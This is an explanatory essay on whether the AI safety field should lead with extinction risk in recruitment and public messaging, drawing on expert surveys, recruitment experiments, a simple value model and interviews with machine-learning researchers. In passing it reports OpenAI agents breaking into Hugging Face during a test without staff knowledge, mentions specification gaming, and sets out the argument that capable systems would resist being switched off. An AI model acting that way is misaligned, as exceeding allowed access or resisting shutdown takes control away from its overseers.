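# Whether the AI safety field should be open about existential risk in its recruitment and public messaging

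## What being open about existential risk means, and how the question arose

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, mainly advanced ones. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people entered the field because they believe that a failure of alignment in a very capable system could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control of its future. They disagree about how to present this belief in recruitment and public messaging. Some would state it first, some would state it only when asked, and others would recruit and campaign on different grounds, such as the scientific interest of the work or the harm that AI already does.

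The question matters because the field grows by persuading people. Field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them, happens through courses, student groups, career advice and fellowships (selective, usually funded programmes in which newcomers do supervised research for some weeks or months). The people who run these have to tell strangers why the work is worth doing, as does anyone who asks a government to regulate AI companies.

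An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the risk that all humans die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, takes extinction to mean that no living member of the species remains. A disaster that killed billions would therefore not count if anyone survived, and the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. "Catastrophe" can mean something far smaller still. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by two MIT groups used it to mean more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to do that much harm by 2030, which is very different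 from a 10% chance of extinction.

Being open about existential risk means telling an audience that it is a reason for one's work, if it is one. A researcher who works to prevent AI-assisted fraud only because she dislikes fraud is not hiding anything if she doesn't mention extinction.

### Five degrees of openness

Suppose a graduate student runs an introductory course on AI safety. She thinks there is about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and she changed fields because of that risk. She could describe the course to a newcomer in any of these ways, ordered from most to least open.

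| Degree | What she might tell the newcomer |
|---|---|
| Opening with extinction | "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills us all or takes the future out of our hands. This course is about preventing that." |
| Naming it among other reasons | "AI systems already help fraudsters, and I worry that later ones could slip out of human control for good. We study both." |
| Mentioning it only when asked | "We learn how to work out what goes on inside a neural network." (If the newcomer then asks about extinction: "Yes, that's why I started.") |
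| Giving other reasons in place of her own | "I started this because companies will need people who can make AI products reliable." |
| Denying it | "No, extinction is science fiction. Nobody here worries about it." |

An extinction-first pitch opens with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and it belongs in the top row. A technical-first pitch opens with a research problem, such as how a model works internally, and can belong in any of the other rows, depending on what the speaker adds later. The clearest moral difference is probably between waiting to be asked about extinction risk and giving a substitute reason for the course. Waiting leaves the newcomer without a fact, while a substitute reason gives them a false belief about why the course exists, even if companies really do need people with that training.

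In practice, the table's categories can be hard to tell apart. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to lay audiences, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that this risk is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He meant starting from people's worries about their children or about data centres. This approach is compatible with full openness if Sherman goes on to tell his listeners about existential risk, but it amounts to substitution if he never does.

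A speaker can also raise existential risk first and still understate it by being vague. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused executives and senior researchers of doing this. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody else can check his account of the private conversations.

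### Why the speaker's own estimate matters

What counts as being open about existential risk depends on what the speaker believes. A person who puts the risk at 1% might honestly tell an audience, "This probably won't happen, but the loss would be so great that I want someone working on it." A person who puts it at 90% would need to say something closer to "I expect this to happen unless we stop it." Each would mislead the audience by using the other's statement. The order in which they give their reasons matters too. Listing extinction third, after bias and fraud, might accurately reflect the first person's motives but would be close to concealment if the second person did it.

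Recent estimates from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies cover much of this range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He later added that the risk from present models is low (Financial Express, *'AI could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

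These numbers are not directly comparable, because Irving named no period and Williams assumed a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's 70% is therefore partly an argument for regulation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a listener learns little from such a probability without knowing its time span and assumptions. Openness does not require a number. Someone who has no estimate can be candid by saying so, as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did when he wrote that he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid the various bad outcomes.

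### What AI researchers estimate

Speakers also make claims about what experts think. The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a preprint, reports the third round, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the likelihood that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This describes existential risk, which includes extinction but is broader.

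AI Impacts fielded a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The table sets the two rounds side by side. The spread for 2023 comes from Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and the quartiles for 2024 from Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

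| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Spread of answers | middle 90% from 0% to 70% | middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, three wordings pooled |
| Number of answers | 1,321 to the general question | 1,489, three wordings pooled |

The doubled median, which campaigners will want to quote, deserves some caution because the mean hardly moved. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors also report, in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, that 51% of respondents to one wording of the question answered 10% or more, so the median for that wording was already at least 10% a year earlier. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

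There are also more serious reasons for doubt. Only about one in ten of those invited in 2024 replied, and nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to reply than unworried ones. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that the sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question, and reported the complaint that talk of speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

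Researchers' answers depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Both results can be right, because a researcher may put 10% on a disaster when asked for a number and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, too, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

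Professional forecasters have tended to give lower estimates. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate near 3% for human extinction from AI this century, according to IDM. Kauk notes that the estimates of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) differ by roughly a factor of ten. He also put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. A student who asks a chatbot may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree on 10%.

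Someone who is open about existential risk can accurately say that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. It would be false to say either that most experts expect AI to kill us or that only a fringe takes the risk seriously.

### From closed doors to public warnings

For years the people who built the field deliberately avoided mass audiences. According to Transformer, one reason was that researchers, executives and policymakers could act on the argument, while the general public mostly could not. It also reports that the early advocates feared that the more people heard about machines far cleverer than humans, the more of them might race to build one. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which took the argument from specialist blogs to the New York Times best-seller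 list and, in Transformer's account, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. This supports the fear, though it is a single case and OpenAI's founders had other motives. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, meanwhile supplied much of the field's early money and talent, which kept it small.

This reticence ended in 2023. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under then-current conditions. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry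 figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

The Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to encourage openness. It explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the statement short to overcome this obstacle. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it in good conscience. This made the list of signatories long, but it also meant that readers could not tell from the statement how worried any of them were.

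Public attention then drifted. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy still titled an interview with Nate Soares *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Its answer was roughly that people had begun to use AI for work, school and birthday parties. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, judged that for most of two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument while attention went to AI's economic promise and dangers. Opinion inside the field was moving the other way. Soares and Yudkowsky, long sceptical of mass persuasion, turned to the public with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

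The lull ended in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the staff running it. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that the pace of progress could extend into AI systems improving themselves. Two days later Coxon resigned and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and colleagues at several companies agreed. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable figure, though he also conceded that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, a prominent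 alignment researcher, warned instead of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in a statement reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

It is unclear how many of their employees share the fear. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former laboratory staff and had released 12 when SMARTmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade concedes that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say agreed more readily to be interviewed, and that safety teams are over-represented. Coxon's charge of softened language also needs qualifying, because the heads of three leading companies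 signed a statement in 2023 that used the word "extinction".

News since then suggests that researchers remain uneasy and divided. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, and about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that a majority wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That figure probably comes from the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, 34% preferred a slower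 pace and 34% a faster one. The samples are too different, and the new one is too small, to show a trend.

### Recruits, academics and the public

A speaker who knows what she believes about existential risk still has to decide how much of it to lead with. The answer may differ by audience because audiences face different decisions.

A recruit is choosing how to spend years of their working life. The reason behind the work affects which project to pick and whether a job in capabilities (making AI systems more powerful, as distinct from safer) would help or harm. Over a course of several weeks, a recruit also has many chances to ask what the organiser really thinks, so an organiser who waits for the question will often get it.

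Academics already have views of their own. An experienced machine-learning researcher can judge whether an alignment problem is interesting and tractable without accepting any estimate of extinction risk, and can help solve it while thinking the risk negligible. Starting with the technical problem is therefore most natural with this audience. A speaker who does raise existential risk needs to get the survey figures right, because these researchers are well placed to notice an overstated claim about what their profession believes.

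Members of the public usually hear one sentence, through a journalist or a short video, and cannot ask questions, so mentioning existential risk "only when asked" is much the same as never mentioning it to them. Campaigners also want something different from the public, namely support for a law or a pause, which does not require understanding neural networks. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he doubts non-experts have enough background to contribute productively, and fears that a movement built on everyone's grievances would drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, in response to whichever organised groups turn up. Their disagreement depends partly on whether people who join over jobs or data centres go on to support measures against extinction, or whether their first concern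 crowds those measures out.

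## How a recruitment message changes who applies and who stays

A student who reads a poster for an AI safety course knows little else about the course, so the wording affects both whether she applies and what she expects. Saying on the poster that AI could cause human extinction probably attracts people who want to work on something with very high stakes and deters people who find the claim implausible or distressing. Those who still apply probably care more than average about preventing extinction. They are also unlikely to be surprised partway through the course to learn that the organisers fear it.

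The closest experiments concern other jobs that people take partly to help others, such as policing and rural health care. A police recruitment trial in Chattanooga, Tennessee, suggests that a job's purpose attracts new applicants less than people who chose the job for that purpose tend to expect. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) reports that 1,194 serving officers gave the wish to help people in their community as their top reason for joining. In the team's postcard trial with 21,878 people, 0.21% of those who got no card applied, compared with 0.32% of those sent a card about service ("Are you ready to serve?"), 0.44% for a card about impact, 0.56% for one about careers and 0.60% for one about the challenge of the job. Only the career and challenge cards differed from no card at the conventional 5% level, and the counts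 were small. If the five groups were of equal size, about nine people applied without a card and about 26 applied after getting the challenge card.

*More Than Public Service*, a paper on a police recruitment postcard experiment, concludes that messages about service don't attract extra applicants. The extra applicants attracted by messages about career and challenge were no worse, as far as the researchers could observe. The parallel with AI safety is loose, because people already know that police officers serve the public, whereas a student may never have heard that AI researchers worry about extinction. Some evidence also points the other way. *Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements* matched German adverts with survey answers from 1,863 recruiters and found that prosocial wording was associated with better applications and better-qualified hires. This is only a correlation,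 and employers who write such adverts may be more attractive for other reasons.

To see whether blunter messages put people off, we can look at a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Rethink Priorities asked about 1,400 American adults how much they liked various causes, and showed each person one of two wordings at random. For AI, one wording described research and regulation to make advanced systems safe, while the other described threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked causes less when they saw the more controversial wording, though the size of the difference varied widely. But liking a cause is very different from applying to work on it, and most courses do not recruit from the general American public.

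Most of what is known about how recruits react to surprises after joining concerns pay. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of health promoters in which those who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. In the paper's own experiment, in Zambia, recruits who had answered a poster about serving the community learned during training that the job also offered a career, and only 4% dropped out that year. A welcome surprise seems to do little harm. It is hard to say whether someone who signed up to study neural networks would feel misled on learning that the field is concerned with human extinction, or would find that reason for the work more interesting than her original one.

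### A simple model

The four effects pull in different directions, and a small formula shows what has to be true for one pitch to beat another:

Value = N × a × (s·v − c·h)

N is the number of people the message reaches, and a is the share of them who apply. Among applicants, s is the share who end up reducing severe risks, and c is the share who go into capabilities work. The value of each person in the first group is v, and the harm each person in the second group does is h. Attraction and deterrence change a, and sorting changes s and c. If fewer people leave because nothing surprises them later, that also changes s and c.

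Every number in the following example is an invention, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Technical-first pitch | Extinction-first pitch |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who apply (a) | 10% | 4% |
| Share who end up reducing severe risks (s) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share who go into capabilities work (c) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of each risk-reducer (v) | 1 | 1 |
| Harm of each capabilities worker (h) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
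| **Total value** | **12.5** | **23** |

The technical-first pitch brings in 100 people, of whom 20 reduce severe risks, 30 go into capabilities work and 50 do neither. If each person who reduces severe risks counts as 1 and each person who goes into capabilities work counts as −0.25, the total is 20 − 7.5 = 12.5. The extinction-first pitch brings in only 40 people, but 24 of them reduce severe risks and four go into capabilities work, so its total is 24 − 1 = 23, an average of 0.575 per applicant. At that average, the extinction-first pitch needs at least 22 or so applicants, about 2.2% of the roughly 1,000 people reached, to match the technical-first pitch.

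Someone who thinks capabilities work is harmless can set h to zero, and the extinction-first pitch still wins narrowly, by 24 to 20. With h at two-thirds, the technical-first pitch's total falls to zero. c should count only people who go into capabilities work because of the programme, since many machine learning students would have done so anyway. Including those students would make technical recruitment look worse than it is.

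The formula also omits people who hear the pitch and don't apply. Some of them will later sit on hiring committees or advise ministers, and they may remember the field for its alarming publicity or for having warned them.

### When places are scarce

The figures so far assume that everyone who applies gets in. Suppose instead that the programme has 20 places and the organisers fill them by lottery. The technical-first pitch then yields 2.5 on average and the extinction-first pitch 11.5. The lead grows from less than double to more than fourfold because a large pool of applicants helps little when the organisers can't tell whom to take.

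Now suppose they interview the applicants, and 80% of those who would go on to reduce severe risks pass, along with 30% of everyone else. They then choose at random among those who pass. From the technical-first pool, 40 people pass, of whom 16 would reduce severe risks. From the extinction-first pool, about 24 pass, of whom about 19 would.

| Screening for 20 places | Technical-first pitch | Extinction-first pitch |
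|---|---|---|
| None (lots) | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Imperfect interview | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| Perfect | 20 | 20 |

If screening were perfect, the message wouldn't matter, because either pool contains at least 20 of the right people. An advert that names extinction acts as a crude screen that requires nothing extra from the organisers, and it is most useful to programmes that have no better one. Fellowships, which can ask applicants about their motives directly, need it less than a course that takes nearly everyone.

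However, organisers can usually judge skill better than motive, and a larger pool lets them pick more skilled people, as in the Zambian experiment. The government was hiring for the new post of community health worker in 48 districts, and Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned half of them a poster about career prospects and the other half a poster about serving the community. Of the 2,457 applicants, 1,585 met the requirements and came to an interview. Those from the career districts had better school exam results and were more likely to want a higher-ranking job later. On average they also scored lower on a measure of attachment to the community (2.34 against 2.51), though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

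Among the most skilled applicants, the two groups were equally attached to the community. The researchers attribute this to very able people having better options elsewhere, so that they apply for a modest rural post only if they care about the people it serves. The hiring panels chose mainly on skill, and so hired skilled people who were still attached to the community. Workers from the career districts made 29% more household visits, held twice as many community meetings, and were no more likely to leave. The share of underweight children in the places they served was 25% lower. All recruits had by then received the same information about careers, so the difference probably came from who had applied.

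This is good evidence that a programme can lead with something other than its mission without filling up with people who don't care about it. But the finding carries over to AI safety only under two conditions. First, able people must have better-paid options outside the programme, which is less true if an AI safety fellowship is also a way into a well-paid job at an AI company. Second, the people hired must stay in work that serves the mission. Nearly all of them did in Zambia, where by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for the professional training that would take them out of the post. That means c in the formula was close to zero. It could be higher in AI safety, because someone who learns how large models work can take that knowledge to a capabilities team.

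Using the same invented numbers, suppose the organisers can't detect motive at all but can pick the ablest 20 from the technical-first pool. To match the extinction-first pitch's 11.5, those who end up reducing severe risks would each have to be worth 3.25 times as much. If greater skill also increases the harm from the others' capabilities work by the same factor, the figure rises to 4.6. A gap that large between a strong researcher and an average one is possible, but it would be hard to select for with an admissions test.

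### When recruits change their minds

The model also treats motives as fixed, but people often acquire their reasons from the work and from their colleagues. If enough technical recruits come to share the concern about existential risk, the technical-first pitch does better because it draws a larger pool. In the example with unlimited places, this requires nine to 11 of the 80 applicants who would not have reduced severe risks to start doing so. Nine are enough if all of them would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, because each conversion then also prevents some harm. With 20 places filled by lot, eight or nine of the 16 recruits who would not have reduced severe risks would have to change their minds, which is a much larger share.

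Recruits who joined out of fear may also burn out, or decide the situation is hopeless and leave. With unlimited places, the extinction-first pitch would lose its lead if 11 of its 24 risk-reducers gave up and none of the technical recruits did. Some effective altruists want recruits to hear more about the good futures that safe AI might allow, partly to guard against such despair.

### Zabel's case for leading with existential risk

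Much of the argument for opening with existential risk was an objection to a third kind of pitch, which began with moral philosophy. For about a decade, people recruiting for work on existential risk often started with effective altruism and its quantitative approach to doing good, or with longtermism. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, mainly because most of the people who will ever live may live then. A newcomer might read about malaria nets, then about future generations, and reach AI some weeks later.

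Claire Zabel, who led work on growing this community at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned the practice of recruiting people through effective altruism and longtermism in a memo for a retreat in July 2022. She published it in June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism*, with a note that it was not the organisation's official view. She mainly argues that people don't need to accept either philosophy to want to work on these risks. Someone who believes that AI or an engineered pandemic could soon kill them and everyone they love has enough reason to act, whatever they think about utilitarianism or people in the distant future. Zabel asks her readers to imagine waking up without their memories and hearing the arguments about imminent risk for the first time. She doubts that they would design a route into the field that started with effective altruism.

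Zabel suspected that the field was losing capable people who found its philosophy too abstract or too demanding, or who simply didn't enjoy it. People already in the field were poorly placed to notice this because the philosophical route had worked on them. Circumstances had also changed, since AI had advanced visibly, more credible people had made the case for concern, and Covid-19 had shown how badly respected institutions can handle a disaster. She also thought that a plainer label would disappoint fewer people later, and it felt "a bit dicey" to her to introduce newcomers to effective altruism while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

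Zabel conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism. She knew of relatively few full-time workers who had come to it because of existential risk alone, although by 2023 this seemed less true than when she first wrote. She also conceded that the philosophical route might select for altruism towards people everywhere, which some of her colleagues particularly wanted in anyone close to powerful technology. She therefore proposed only a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, along with many more experiments.

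Her concession about past recruits is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly all outreach began with effective altruism, nearly all recruits would have come that way even if another message would have worked better. Comparing the two routes requires knowing how many people each reached (N in the formula), and nobody seems to have counted.

Several replies to the memo discussed what would happen after people joined. Nick Laing expected many listeners to agree with a warning about extinction but few to devote their lives to preventing it, because lasting movements have usually had a deep philosophy behind them. Jelle Donders pointed out that an effective altruist will work on existential risk while it looks like the top priority and move on if that changes, but someone recruited for that cause alone may not move on. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, shared this worry and added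 a concern about integrity, since it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason while secretly wanting them to do it for another. Zabel answered that public relations had not been her main motive, since many organisers already cared most about AI or other catastrophes and were using terms that fitted their aims poorly.

A commenter called Arepo raised perhaps the most awkward objection, that "you and everyone you love might die" is just as good a reason to prevent a disaster that kills 90% of people as one that kills everybody. A recruit who joins for that reason will still be surprised if she finds that her new colleagues care only about the risk of total extinction or permanent collapse.

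In the same discussion, David Moss of Rethink Priorities said he knew of no empirical work directly comparing these approaches. Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $88,240 for experiments on such branding, and Rethink Priorities has since published three pilot studies. In one, about 1,200 British adults rated names with short descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. People in an American sample also preferred the bare term "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". Prediction markets on six of the comparisons got four wrong, underrating AI safety in particular, so the intuitions of people who follow this debate are a poor guide to public reactions.

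These results support Zabel's doubts about longtermism as a public label. They provide little evidence on her main proposal, because people were rating labels, not deciding on a career. They also differ from some earlier findings. A commenter on Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Long-termism vs. Existential Risk* cited earlier Rethink Priorities tests in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public, while AI risk did not do especially well.

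### Nanda's two claims

Neel Nanda made a similar proposal shortly after joining Anthropic, more than a year before Zabel published hers. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, argued that an introduction needs to establish either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within the speaker's lifetime or that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He thinks either claim is enough to justify spending a career on the problem under most reasonable moral views. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* likewise argues that most high-priority work doesn't depend on longtermism, and that facts about the world are more useful to discuss.

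Nanda reasons that a listener will tolerate only so many strange ideas, and that each extra premise is another chance to lose her. If he could introduce only one strange idea, he would choose the probability of extinction, because people who accept that probability mostly agree about what to do next, whereas those who accept only the philosophy often disagree. He had in mind a conversation of ten minutes or more, mostly about whatever the listener doubts. He also gave his own estimate for AI, 10–20%, alongside the 1% that the argument needs.

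Although Nanda wants to open with the risk of extinction, he acknowledges that people can accept all this intellectually and still be unable to motivate themselves with it, because the subject can be depressing. He finds it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who value the work. This suggests that people may stay in the field for a different reason than the one that brought them in.

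Ben Millwood objected that a recruit needs reason to believe both that the problem is important and that the available work makes things better. Nanda accepted the point. Another commenter assumed that $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If seven generations of lost lives are counted, that works out to about $1,780 per life saved, compared with about $4,500 for a good malaria programme. The advantage is not overwhelming for so uncertain an estimate, and it might not justify a career change for someone who gives no weight to the further future. Others in the thread thought the same reduction would cost less than a tenth as much, which would make Nanda's short argument much stronger.

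Another objection is that people who accept that AI could be powerful enough to end humanity, but don't share the speaker's values, may decide that they want to control it. The commenter who raised this found it a fairly compelling story that people who accepted only part of the argument for existential risk had founded DeepMind and OpenAI. The example above assumes that each capabilities worker does the same harm, 0.25, whichever pitch brought them in. If the four from the extinction-first pool each did harm of about 2.9 instead, that pool would lose its whole advantage, and a single founder of a leading AI company could plausibly do more harm than the four together. But the argument has long been public, and would-be founders don't need a student course to find it. The objection is a better reason to be careful about who gets influence and training than to leave existential risk off a poster.

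### AI safety as ordinary engineering

Zabel and Nanda wanted to drop the philosophy from the pitch but still mention extinction. Some organisers would also leave extinction out of the opening and present AI safety as ordinary engineering. AI systems are becoming more powerful, they make mistakes, and people increasingly rely on them. Some already show specification gaming, meeting the letter of their goal in a way their designers did not intend. Engineers would want to fix this even if there were no chance of extinction, just as they want bridges to stay up. On this view, human extinction is the extreme case of a familiar kind of failure, and newcomers can learn about it after they understand the milder cases.

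One tactical argument for this approach is that a talk that opens with superhuman AI easily turns into a dispute about whether a machine could be smarter than the listener. Supporters can also point to the police postcards, where an appeal to the challenge of the job did best, and to *How to Attract Talent* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment where highlighting career advancement brought in more men for entry-level jobs, including well-qualified men who suited the work. In the discussion of Zabel's memo, David Nash thought that senior professionals in particular were more interested in AI safety as a field than in existential risk as a category.

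Supporters of the engineering pitch admit that it doesn't explain why AI safety deserves more effort than other useful engineering, and that it may leave colleagues disagreeing about how much their work matters. Fuchs and colleagues also found that adverts shape what science and engineering students believe about the employer and the job. A recruit who has read only about reliable products may reasonably assume that they are the aim and choose her projects accordingly.

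How much a recruit's motives matter depends on how free she is to choose her work. Vanessa, an alignment researcher who described preventing existential risk from AI as her life's mission, wrote in reply to Zabel that she would gladly take on talented people who worked on her problems only because the mathematics was interesting. She can do this because she chooses the problems they work on. A student who will later choose her own research topic and employer has no one to make those choices for her.

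## How machine-learning researchers react when extinction is mentioned

Established machine-learning researchers are harder to recruit than students, but they already know how to do research, and they supervise students who may follow them into AI safety. The usual advice is to open with a technical problem and discuss extinction only if asked. Most of the evidence for this advice comes from four studies published between 2022 and 2025. Only one assigned messages at random, and none followed researchers long enough to see whether they changed careers.

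### An hour of argument

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates chose 92 at random from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and added five whom others had recommended. Most worked in universities, their average age was about 31, and PhD students were the largest group. Gates (2022) explained in a talk that the invitation left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample.

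Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI, and later asked for reactions to two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, instructions that are very hard to translate into a mathematical goal. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off, since they can't achieve their goals while off. If both are right, humanity may get only one attempt at building a very capable system, because one with the wrong goal would resist correction.

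At some point in the interview, 55 of the researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions, while 40 never did. Since 58 rejected it at some point, at least 18 both accepted and rejected it within the hour. Many were probably thinking aloud about something new to them, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety.

Those who objected often did so on engineering grounds, expecting ordinary progress to solve the problem or testing to catch it before release. Some pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. They were even more sceptical of the off-switch argument, and replied that nobody would design a system with such incentives or that people would be watching it. Seventeen worried more about misuse of AI, and 11 thought humanity faced worse large-scale dangers. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews,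 and Gates thought this may have influenced how people felt about such dangers.

Researchers' expectations of progress mattered too. About a fifth thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would never arrive. Someone who believes this has little reason to take seriously a warning about losing control of it. But the belief was not always firm, since nine of the 30 people who said AGI would never come also gave a rough date for it in the same conversation.

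Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. That share overstates their interest, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. Among the others, some had their own research priorities, and some wanted to see the problem in existing systems first.

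Five to six months after their interviews, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation with a stranger, but there was no comparison group, participants may have wanted to please a friendly interviewer, and a "lasting effect" need not mean greater concern. One person also sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked that work systematically.

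The interviews show that many researchers will discuss the case for existential risk at length and some will keep thinking about it. They don't show how researchers react to a pitch that opens with extinction, because Gates's two questions went no further than "this is dangerous" and came after much ordinary conversation. The audience of the Stanford talk answered the same questions from Gates more favourably than the interviewees had, but they had just heard 23 minutes on how AI could end humanity. The talk may have persuaded them, or people who attend such talks may be more sympathetic to begin with.

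### What researchers like to read

Gates and Collin Burns then tested which introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) describes their pilot, in which about 28 randomly selected conference authors worked through the same eight essays and talks. Everyone was given the same suggested order. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

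| Overall rank | Material | Step in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 1 |
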